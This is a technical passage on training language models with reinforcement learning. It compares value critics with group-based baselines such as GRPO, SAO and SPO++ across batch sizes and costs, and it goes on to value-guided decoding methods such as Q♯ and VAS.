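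Li²SAO starts by sampling eight responses per prompt and training the policy with GRPO's advantages while the critic learns, so the policy doesn't rely on an untrained critic. The critic learns to predict each response's reward minus its group's average, which keeps it from lowering its loss just by learning which problems are hard. It doesn't train on the opening text that responses share, since nothing there shows which of them will succeed. An additional loss pushes the critic's final estimate for a correct response above its final estimate for a wrong one.

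Training switches permanently to single rollouts once the critic explains more than 20% of the differences within groups and ranks more than 65% of right-wrong pairs correctly for ten steps in a row. The switch can't happen before step 60 and happens at step 150 at the latest. In these runs, it happened at steps 142 and 137. After the switch, the critic learns from ordinary final rewards.

Li²SAO finished with the best average on both tasks, but the results at step 100 raise a doubt about the comparison. Before the switch, the critic couldn't have affected the policy, and Li²SAO used the same kind of advantages as GRPO. Yet it was 7.4 points ahead on text-only AIME problems, even though the two had nearly the same accuracy on the training problems (68% and 67%). The lead must have come from the different clipping, other details of the set-up or chance, any of which could also account for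 a gap of one or two points at step 500.

Bai and colleagues then trained two 30-billion-parameter models as software agents. On SWE-Bench Verified, the SAO reproduction beat GRPO by 25.4% to 24.6% with one model (a difference of four problems) and by 53.2% to 52.8% with the other (two problems). GSPO, a critic-free method that weights and clips whole responses, scored slightly higher than the reproduction both times, at 25.8% and 53.6%. Li²SAO scored highest, at 27.2% and 54.2%.

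The reproduction therefore gives only weak support for critics in agent training, with a smaller advantage over GRPO than Hou and colleagues found. Value pretraining may explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways. SAO outperformed GRPO only after about 400 steps, whereas Bai and colleagues stopped after 500 steps in maths and 200 in software, and their main experiments used a much smaller model.

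### How much training the critic needs first

Recommendations for training the critic before the policy range from no steps to a separate large-scale pretraining stage. Yuan and colleagues tested three lengths. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspected that the longest run overfitted, but a five-point difference on so few problems could be chance.

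Their loss curve also had two phases. The loss first fell quickly, which they interpret as the critic finding the right range for its estimates. It then fell more slowly, when they think the critic learned which tokens help. If they are right, a brief warm-up mostly teaches the critic the range, and it needs more training before it can assign credit to individual tokens.

Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a warm-up in their small test, but used 15 warm-up iterations in their larger experiments. Hou and colleagues call large-scale pretraining essential, but they publish neither the amount of data nor a score without pretraining. Their set-up lists only ten warm-up steps, the same as in the reproduction.

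Much of this disagreement may come from how far each method relies on the critic's later estimates. VAPO relied on them almost completely for early tokens, and lost 49 points without pretraining its critic. The SAO reproduction gave the final reward at least half its weight at every token, and it started slowly but mostly recovered. The test by Qi and colleagues began at λ = 1, where an untrained critic adds noise but no bias, and ran for 1,500 iterations, which was ample time to recover from a poor start. λ is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the methods also started their critics from different models, and VAPO's reward model was a particularly bad starting point.

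A developer without a pretrained critic can therefore begin with λ close to 1, or train on groups until the critic is ready, as Li²SAO does. Both options use more rollouts at the start, but pretraining a critic also uses rollouts before the policy begins to learn.

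## Choosing between a value model and more samples in training

A developer who can keep a value model stable still has to decide whether to train one or use the same compute for more rollouts. The better option depends mainly on how many rollouts each update uses and how much compute each rollout takes.

### DeepSeek's reasons for training without a critic

Value models were standard when developers mainly used reinforcement learning to fit models to human preferences. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek chose GRPO for R1 partly because PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages for the optimizer. At that rate, a policy with 32 billion parameters needs 512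 gigabytes. A value model of the same size needs another 512, which is more than six 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold.

DeepSeek also considered the critic's task too hard. A critic has to predict the final reward from the text so far, and its only feedback is the final result. In long reasoning, the model may correct or contradict what it wrote earlier. DeepSeek concluded that this makes a partial response an even poorer guide to the final reward.

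DeepSeek's published comparison of PPO and GRPO doesn't settle that question. It used the MATH benchmark and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion for each token, whereas R1-Zero's responses could run to 65,536 tokens. PPO did much worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but nearly matched it at λ = 1. DeepSeek counted this sensitivity against PPO because tuning λ takes extra runs. But the poor result at 0.95 is consistent with the faults that Yuan and colleagues found in PPO's critics, which developers can now repair, so it is weak evidence against critics in general.

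DeepSeek also objects to PPO's KL penalty. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response collects a larger total penalty, which may discourage long reasoning. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. This objection doesn't concern the critic, and PPO users can also move the penalty to the loss or drop it, as Open-Reasoner-Zero did.

A critic also complicates the training code. It needs its own optimizer, learning rate and warm-up, and someone has to choose λ or α. Venkatraman and colleagues, who favour value functions, accept that the gains have to justify this extra infrastructure. According to a summary on daily.dev, value functions were unpopular in reinforcement learning by December 2025, and John Schulman, who helped develop PPO and GAE, discussed why in an interview.

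*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) sums up the case against critics as two arguments, that they require too many computing resources and that their estimates are unreliable. It rejects the second, attributing the instability to how developers optimize critics. Its method takes a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run, freezes the critic, and continues training the policy with the critic's calibrated estimate as the only reward.

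### When more rollouts are expensive

A critic the same size as the model being trained roughly doubles the memory needed for training, but it increases total computation by much less because it doesn't generate text. In one set of agent experiments by Wei and colleagues, generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. Training agents can also mean paying for sandboxes (isolated computers where agents can run commands safely), tool and API calls, and language models that act as judges. GPU time and these expenses rise with the number of rollouts, so learning more from each rollout becomes more valuable as tasks get longer.

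Waiting for the slowest attempt in a group can also take a long time. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of taking ten minutes and a 10% chance of taking an hour. The average is 15 minutes, but 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one attempt that takes an hour.

Some environments don't allow a group of attempts from the same starting point. A maths problem or a sandboxed programming task can be restarted exactly, but in a conversation with a real customer or on a live website, the first attempt changes the situation. A critic avoids this problem because it needs only one attempt.

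### More than 1,200 runs at different batch sizes

Most comparisons between critics and groups use a single batch size (the number of rollouts in each policy update). VAPO's developers used 512 and SAO's used 128. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University published a study that varied the batch size. It covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

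| | Control tasks | Maths | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small two-layer network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Runs of each version | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six controls. The terminal agents typed commands in a sandbox, and hidden tests of the result determined the reward.

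PPO and GRPO used the same objective, including the same rule for ignoring tokens whose probability had changed too much. Clipping therefore doesn't confound this comparison as it did in the SAO results, where different clipping explained most of the lead over standard GRPO. GRPO usually sampled 16 rollouts per prompt, while PPO sampled one. PPO's critic learned from final rewards and received information hidden from the policy. For language models, the critic was also pretrained.

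The researchers ran PPO with α, which ties λ to response length, set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. A lower α makes PPO rely more on the critic's later estimates.

A method counted as leading if its score was higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference. In the next table, "parity" means that PPO no longer led from that batch size upwards and that the two methods tied at the largest size.

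| Task | PPO with α = 0.1 | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Parity at 65,536 | Parity at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
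| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Parity at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Parity from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Maths | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Parity from 1,024 | Parity from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Parity at 2,048 | Parity at 2,048 |

PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. GRPO usually needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were longer or more complex, and when PPO relied less on the critic's later estimates. In the control tasks, PPO with α = 1.5 scored almost exactly the same as PPO with λ = 1, so at that setting the critic was useful mainly as a baseline.

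The scores are average percentages on five maths benchmarks and on two benchmarks for terminal agents, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
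| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In maths, the critic's largest lead was under three points, and it shrank to less than one by 256 rollouts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a critic, using 512 rollouts per update. These results suggest it may have lost little by doing so, although R1-Zero was far larger and its responses were much longer. For terminal agents, the critic's lead reached 5.9 points.

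The terminal results come from only nine training runs, one for each score in the table. The standard errors come from repeated tests of each trained model, so they leave out the variation between training runs. The parity at 2,048 is also a result from a single batch size, the largest tested.

In maths, giving the critic a reference solution hidden from the policy made little difference to the trained policy's performance. At the last token of a response, the critic with the reference solution had an explained variance of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a critic without it. But the policies trained with the two critics had average test scores within 0.3 points of each other. The maths comparison therefore also applies to developers who have no reference solutions.

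### Why the lead depends on batch size

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how closely each method's update points in the direction that would raise the average reward fastest. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They ignore the update's size because the optimizers used for language models largely rescale it anyway. For a batch of B rollouts,

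expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the method's alignment, the cosine that remains after averaging over unlimited rollouts. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single-rollout gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

The formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the average gradient has length 1, its component in the right direction has length c. The noise in a batch has a mean squared length of ν/B and is on average at right angles to both the average gradient and the right direction, so the update's length is about √(1 + ν/B). Dividing c by this length gives the cosine. The approximation works well when the update's length varies little from batch to batch.

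Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 200, while a group average gives c = 1 and ν = 1,000. The critic's updates are less noisy, but its errors turn them slightly away from the correct direction.

| Rollouts per update | Cosine with the critic | Cosine with the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 512 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1,222 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
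| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The critic needs 128 rollouts to reach a cosine of 0.5, and the group average needs 333. But no number of rollouts takes the critic past 0.8. Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which the lead changes:

B = (0.8² × 1,000 − 1² × 200) / (1² − 0.8²) = 440 / 0.36 ≈ 1,222

The same formula shows why relying less on the critic's later estimates helps. If doing so raises the critic's alignment to 0.95 and its noise scale to 400, the critic stays ahead until the batch size reaches about 5,150 rollouts. If a longer task doubles both methods' noise scales, that crossover point doubles too.

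Gradient noise tends to grow with the number of actions. Each action adds a random term to the gradient, and these terms are uncorrelated, so their mean squared lengths add. With a reward between 0 and 1, the variance of the simplest gradient estimate therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. When Wei and colleagues raised the number of actions from 5 to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah.

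A test of the formula in the control tasks compared updates with a reference gradient from about two million rollouts. Estimates of c and ν from batches of 65,536 rollouts predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO in HalfCheetah, and it had a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so even the noise reduction expected from a critic isn't guaranteed.

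Wei and colleagues didn't estimate c and ν for language models, whose training differs in ways that weaken the link between the cosine and progress. The language-model results follow the same pattern, but developers can't yet use the formula to choose a batch size.

### The comparison in GPU-hours

At equal batch sizes, a critic adds compute, so it makes training more efficient only if fewer rollouts are needed. For terminal agents, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 rollouts per update took an estimated 91 H100-hours and scored 33.8, while GRPO with 512 rollouts per update took 342 and scored 32.9.

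The estimate leaves out about 50 hours for pretraining the critic. Including them raises PPO's total to 141 hours, from 27% of GRPO's total to 41%. Several runs from the same starting model can share one pretrained critic, so a developer's actual figure is between the two.

The scores are also similar only on the two test benchmarks. On 500 held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, GRPO with 512 rollouts scored 61.5 and PPO with 128 scored 56.1. The GPU-hours therefore overstate the savings for a developer who mainly wants good results on tasks like those in training.

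With 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute. Wei and colleagues conclude that critics are worth using only at small budgets. Their scores for terminal agents are open to another interpretation. On the two benchmarks, PPO with α = 1.5 scored 38.8 with 512 rollouts per update, almost the same as GRPO's 38.9 with four times as many, so PPO reached that score with less compute. On the held-out tasks, however, GRPO scored 70.8 and PPO 62.3, which suggests the larger batches were worth the extra compute.

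Developers can estimate the break-even point for their own tasks. Let C be the cost of generating one rollout and training the policy on it, and let q be the extra cost of training the critic on that rollout. The critic pays for itself, apart from its pretraining, if

rollouts needed with the critic / rollouts needed without it < C / (C + q)

The figures at 2,048 rollouts imply that q is between 22% and 41% of C, so to break even, training with the critic would need to reach the same result with 18% to 29% fewer rollouts. If sandbox and API charges doubled C, 10% to 17% fewer rollouts would be enough.

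The GPU-hours leave out the sandboxes' processor time, which rises roughly with the number of rollouts, and the time that hardware sits idle. Including these costs would probably favour the critic. But the GPU-hours also leave out two costs that count against the critic: the runs needed to tune it and the extra memory it occupies. The memory may decide the matter for a developer with few machines.

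Every run also had 200 updates, so a run with 128 rollouts per update used 25,600 rollouts in total, while one with 2,048 used 409,600. Continuing the smaller run for longer might have been a better use of compute than enlarging the batch, but the experiments didn't test this. They also used only one starting model for maths and one for agent tasks, and didn't vary the size of the critic.

Both methods learned from complete rollouts, so the critic could reduce compute only by making each rollout more informative. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) goes further, with a method close to Sutskever's idea of learning before a task is over. It generates a small number of tokens from saved prefixes of earlier rollouts, then uses the critic's estimates to assign credit without needing a final reward for every update. If this works on long tasks, it could save much more compute than Wei and colleagues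 measured, because most of the compute goes into generating text. Training would also depend far more on the critic's accuracy.

### V0.5: a predicted baseline and a few samples

Some methods combine the two approaches. Wei and colleagues mention EVPO, which uses explained variance to choose between a critic and a group average. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages a small group's results with a prediction from V0, the model that evaluates a prompt using the policy's past results.

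V0.5 scores a success as +1 and a failure as −1. If v is the average score of k rollouts and V is V0's prediction on the same scale, the baseline is

w · v + (1 − w) · V

The group's average is noisy, with a variance of at most 1/k. The prediction has no sampling noise but may be wrong by some amount Δ. The weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

w = Δ² / (Δ² + 1/k)

Δ isn't known in advance, so V0.5 estimates Δ² as (v − V)² − 1/k, or as zero if that is negative. The group's average therefore counts only when its squared difference from the prediction exceeds 1/k, the allowance for noise.

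Suppose V0 gives a problem a 50% chance, so V = 0, and the policy writes four answers. If three are correct, v is 0.5 and (v − V)² is 0.25, which is no more than 1/4, so the baseline stays at 0. If all four are correct, v is 1, the estimate of Δ² is 0.75, and w and the baseline are both 0.75. All four answers then get a positive advantage, so V0.5 can learn from such groups, while GRPO can't.

V0.5 also generates more rollouts when the disagreement is large. It starts with four per prompt and adds two at a time until the total reaches about 16 − 1/Δ², using the latest estimate of Δ². When the prediction and the results agree, it stops at four. For efficiency, it stops adding rollouts for the whole batch once fewer than a quarter of the prompts need more.

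Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on six benchmarks. V0.5 learned faster than GRPO and DAPO with groups of 16, and its final accuracy was more than 10% higher on some benchmarks. V0.5 still beat GRPO when the number of rollouts was fixed at four or eight per prompt.

The better baseline probably explains only part of this gain. The experiments kept the total number of rollouts per update constant, so a batch with four rollouts per problem covered four times as many problems as a batch with 16. GRPO also had a small KL penalty that V0.5 lacked. V0's training data included GRPO runs of the same Qwen model, so its predictions may be less accurate for a policy that was not in that data.

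With one or two rollouts per prompt, V0.5 failed to converge. The possible averages are so far apart that chance alone can look like a conflict with V0's prediction. For example, if V0 predicts a 60% chance of success, V is 0.2. A single failure gives (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, which exceeds the allowance of 1, even though failures should happen 40% of the time. The baseline then moves towards the failure, which reduces the penalty for it. V0.5 is therefore unsuitable for environments that allow only one attempt, although such environments are among the strongest reasons to use a predicted value.

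Training the improved V0 took 128 GPUs about 40 hours, or roughly 5,100 GPU-hours. That is about a hundred times the GPU-hours used to pretrain the terminal-agent critic, though the GPUs may differ. Using this much compute makes sense only if many training runs share the model. V0.5 also doesn't assign separate credit to individual tokens, so it replaces the critic only as a baseline.

### SPO++: carrying past results forward

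A developer can also get a baseline without a value network by recording how the policy did on each prompt earlier in training. Single-stream policy optimization (SPO) keeps a count of successes and failures for every prompt, with older results counting for less. The baseline is successes divided by the total, and a new rollout's advantage is its reward minus that baseline. SPO needs only one rollout per prompt, so no rollout has to wait for others on the same prompt to finish.

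*SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to asynchronous training, where a slow rollout can arrive after rollouts from newer policies. It records which policy version produced each result and multiplies the result's weight by 0.875 for every later version. Suppose a prompt has a success from one version ago, a failure from three versions ago and a success from eight versions ago. The weights are 0.875, 0.67 and 0.34, so the baseline is (0.875 + 0.34) / (0.875 + 0.67 + 0.34), or about 0.64. In practice, the calculation also includes results collected before training.

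SPO++ corrects a second problem, which affects any method that centres advantages over responses but averages the loss over tokens. Take a successful response of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1 and a failed one of 900 tokens with an advantage of −1. The average advantage is zero over responses but −0.8 over tokens, so the update mostly lowers probabilities. SPO++ subtracts the average over tokens, which changes the advantages to +1.8 and −0.2, so they sum to zero across the 1,000 tokens. SPO++ then rescales the advantages.

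Ruan and colleagues tested this on small Qwen3.5 models in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on maths with Python. The table gives the average reward over all of training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Model size | SPO | SPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.8 billion | 0.532 | 0.722 |
| ALFWorld | 2 billion | 0.522 | 0.681 |
| Maths with Python | 0.8 billion | 0.217 | 0.242 |

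By the end of training, the leads were five to eight percentage points. In a shorter test on ALFWorld, the full method improved a measure of early learning by 13 points. The token-based average accounted for 10.7 of those points, and the other changes, including the dating of results, accounted for 2.3. The smaller gain had a standard deviation of nearly 10 points across three runs, so there is little evidence that the other changes helped.

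The experiments also compare SPO++ only with SPO, not with GRPO or a critic. A simpler record, the average of each prompt's last eight rewards, had already failed as a replacement for SAO's critic. SPO++ weights its record more carefully, but the experiments don't show whether this is enough to match a trained critic.

Past results are useful only if prompts are repeated before the policy has changed much. The ALFWorld experiments had 128 tasks and used 128 rollouts per step, so each task came up about once per step on average. With 1,500 maths problems, the average gap was about 12 updates, by which point a result's weight has fallen to 0.2. R1-Zero went through its data only 1.6 times during training, so the gap was about 6,500 steps, and a record that fades to 0.2 in 12 updates would be worthless. A critic can generalise from one prompt to another, which a separate record for each prompt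 can't do.

### A decision procedure

1. Check whether several attempts can start from the same point. If they can't, use a critic. If the same tasks return every few updates, a running record such as SPO++ is cheaper to try.

2. Estimate how many rollouts each update can use. For long agent tasks with a few hundred or fewer, begin with a critic. For short maths problems with a thousand or more, begin with groups. If a suitable pretrained predictor such as V0 is available, groups of four or eight with a predicted baseline are worth testing in between.

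3. Add up the full cost of a rollout, including sandboxes, API charges and waiting time, and compare it with the cost of training the critic. The break-even formula gives the share of rollouts that the critic must save. Count its pretraining separately, and check that it fits in memory.

4. Before relying on a critic, train it on final rewards and measure its explained variance against those rewards. Start with α between 0.5 and 1.5, or with λ = 1 if the critic has had little training. Lower values rely more on its later estimates and lost ground in large batches.

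5. Run both methods on a small scale with the same total cost, clipping rule and set of problems, and repeat each run with at least one more random seed. Choose between them on held-out tasks that resemble the model's intended work. If the difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, use groups, because they are simpler to maintain.

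## Changing next-token probabilities with a value model

A value model can also improve a policy's answers without changing the policy's weights. At each step, the value model estimates how good the finished answer would be after each candidate token, and the decoding program shifts probability towards the candidates with higher estimates.

### Reward with a penalty for leaving the original model

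Always choosing the token with the highest estimate would work badly. The estimates contain errors, and the policy's own probabilities reflect grammar, facts and style that the reward may not measure. Most methods therefore look for the policy π that maximizes the reward minus a penalty for leaving the original model, π₀:

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the complete responses y that π writes. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. A small β makes the penalty light and the guidance strong. (Several papers use β for the strength itself, which is 1/β here.)

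To find the best policy, let Z be the average of exp(R/β) over responses from the original model, and let

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z. With this in place of R, the quantity to maximize becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and KL is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*.

A language model needs this target as next-token probabilities. Adding up π*(y) over all the responses that start with prefix s and then token a gives

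π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/β)

Q*(s, a) = β ln E[ exp(R/β) | s, a ]

The sign ∝ means the program divides the results by their sum so the probabilities add up to 1. The expectation covers all the ways the original model might finish the answer. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) calls such values "soft" and shows that they reproduce the whole-response target exactly, but only if every prefix has a soft value.

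### Exact and plain values

Many methods use the plain action value, E[R | s, a], in place of Q*. Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. If the original model finishes the answer, it succeeds 30% of the time after A and 60% after B. With β = 0.2, the plain version multiplies the two probabilities by e^1.5 and e^3, which gives weights of 2.69 and 8.03. The exact version, which uses Q*, multiplies them by the averages of exp(R/β), which are 0.3 × e^5 + 0.7 and 0.6 × e^5 + 0.4. The weights are then 27.1 and 35.8.

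| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Plain value | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Exact value, Q* | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Probability with plain guidance | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability with exact guidance | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The plain version changes the token probabilities more because it assumes that guidance stops after this token. If guidance continues, the policy can usually still reach a right answer after A. For example, if one more guided choice decides the result, the policy succeeds 98.5% of the time after A and 99.6% after B. In that case, plain guidance at the earlier choice raises the overall success rate only from 99.1% to 99.3% but increases the KL from 0.81 to 0.89.

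As β approaches zero, exact guidance produces the same distribution as sampling from the original model and keeping only the correct answers. B's probability stays at about 0.57, whereas under plain guidance it approaches 1.

On hard problems, plain guidance can instead be too weak. If the chances of success are 1% after A and 2% after B, plain guidance at β = 0.2 raises the odds of B by 5%, while exact guidance raises them by 60%.

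Plain and exact guidance always rank the candidates in the same order when rewards are pass-or-fail, but they can disagree when rewards are graded. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one branch always earns 0.1 and the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The plain values are 0.1 and 0.05, so strong plain guidance picks the safe branch. Exact guidance picks the risky one, because later guidance can find the path that earns 1.

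The exact value is no harder to learn when the reward is pass or fail. If p is the original model's chance of success after a token, then

Q* = β ln(1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

An ordinary value model that estimates p is therefore enough, and a developer only has to change the formula that uses it. Graded rewards, however, require a value model that predicts the whole distribution of outcomes. The plain value is still convenient in training methods. *VIMPO* (2026), for example, uses it to avoid estimating future KL penalties.

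### The first methods used plain values

In October 2023, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues) used a value model to guide PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. The method weighed each token's gain in value against the KL at that token alone, and the plain value is the right one for that narrower goal. The value model was trained on the frozen policy's responses. One version used the final reward as the label for every prefix. Another bootstrapped its labels by averaging its own estimates for all possible next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Guidance took one call to the value model per token.

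When the reward was the length of the response, both versions gained more reward for the same KL than policies trained with PPO or direct preference optimization. When the reward measured helpfulness and harmlessness, guiding each token was little better than those methods, and using the value model to choose between short blocks of text worked much better. This may be because the value estimates were noisy. Given two complete answers, the value models picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model.

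Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. Their value model (VAS) also learned from the frozen policy's responses, with labels that blended the final reward and the model's own estimates from later in the response. Its input is the prefix plus one candidate token, so it must evaluate each candidate separately. Because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, VAS scores only the most likely ones (20 in the summarization tests) and gives the rest the average of those scores.

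When VAS was applied to a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to those of a PPO-trained policy 60% of the time. VAS won 49% of comparisons with the best of 128 ordinary samples, using less than a sixth of the computation. Han and colleagues present the plain formula as the solution to the whole-response problem, but it generally isn't.

### Q♯ and the exact value

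Zhou and colleagues built Q♯ to use the exact value. To collect training data, the guided policy writes an answer up to a random point and the original model finishes it. The original model has to write the endings because Q* is defined by averaging over its continuations. The guided policy writes the openings so that the data includes prefixes that guidance leads to but the original model would rarely write. Q♯ trains its value model on the results, then repeats the process once with the improved value model.

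The table shows accuracy in percent on school-level problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), with a value model of one billion parameters and β = 0.1. The last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers from the original model.

| Policy and test | Original | Plain guidance | Q♯ | KL, plain | KL, Q♯ | Vote over eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 85.8 |
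| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.7 | 57.0 |

Exact guidance improved accuracy over plain guidance by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, but its KL was less than half as large. The small accuracy gap fits the theory, since both versions rank candidates in the same order when rewards are pass or fail. Plain guidance was also harder to tune. As its strength increased, accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model.

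Voting over eight ordinary answers improved accuracy much more than either kind of guidance. Voting over eight guided answers raised accuracy by a further 0.9 to 3.6 points. Guidance therefore adds something that voting doesn't, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether using the same extra computation to generate more ordinary answers would have added as much.

Guidance has a clearer advantage when the policy has learned a poor strategy. In one test, a model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. After pre-training, it picked a branch at random and followed it, so with five branches it was right a fifth of the time. Three methods that trained the policy failed to fix this, and one of them reduced accuracy to zero. Plain guidance and Q♯ reached nearly 100% accuracy, probably because a value model only has to recognise which branch leads to the goal.

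Zhou and colleagues also compared losses for training the value model. Cross-entropy led to 67.4% accuracy on held-out MATH problems, compared with 65.4% for squared error. This result is one of the few pieces of direct evidence for treating value estimation as classification.

### Two small models as a value function

Rearranging the formula for π* gives another way to get a value:

β ln( π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

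where V* is the exact value of the prefix. If reinforcement learning or preference training has produced a good approximation of π*, comparing its probabilities with those of its starting model reveals how much better each token is than the prefix as a whole. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, use a small tuned model and its untuned version in this way to guide a larger model. They call the result an implicit value. The larger model's probability for each token is multiplied by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, raised to a power that sets the strength.

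This method takes two extra passes per token, one for each small model, and covers the whole vocabulary at once, but all the models must split text into tokens the same way. The ratio also describes what would improve the small model, which may not improve the large one.

Each training example was a pair of responses, with one marked as preferred. The full method also uses an ordinary, "explicit" value model to choose between chunks of text. With existing seven-billion-parameter models as guides, it raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval 2.0 from 19.5% to 26.5%, and the larger Mixtral's from 25.6% to 33.8%.

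Separate tests with GPT-2 models show which part of the method was responsible for the results. The table gives the average reward for the largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Guidance | Positive film reviews | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | −0.89 |
| Explicit value at each token | 2.57 | −0.84 |
| Implicit value at each token | 4.47 | −0.60 |
| Explicit value for choosing chunks | 4.84 | 1.48 |
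| Implicit at each token, explicit for chunks | 5.41 | 1.57 |

Guiding individual tokens helped a lot with sentiment, which depends heavily on word choice, but hardly at all with summaries. In both tasks, choosing between chunks alone did better than guiding tokens alone.

### Retraining on guided outputs

*Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) retrains the value model on the guided model's responses. In the first round, the original model writes four responses per prompt, and the label for each prefix is the final reward of its response. In the second round, the guided model writes the responses. The value model has one billion parameters and scores the 20 most likely next tokens.

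In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the guided responses of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to the unguided ones 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for VAS and 72.5% for direct preference optimization. In summarization, the reward under older guidance methods fell once the KL divergence passed 0.4, but it stayed higher with the retrained value model. The effect of retraining was also tested by using the value model to choose between blocks of dialogue. The average reward was 2.8 after one round, 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three, so most of the gain after the first round came from the second.

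Unlike Q♯, this method lets the guided policy finish the answers, so its labels are closer to what guidance will achieve. But the labels leave out the future KL penalty, which Q* subtracts. In the example with tokens A and B, a perfect value model of this kind would estimate 0.985 for A and 0.996 for B. Guiding the original model with those values would give B a probability of 0.41, almost the same as before, because the estimates don't account for how much more steering it takes to succeed after A than after B. Two rounds with an imperfect value model don't reach those estimates, but more rounds wouldn't lead to the exact value either.

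### Computation per token

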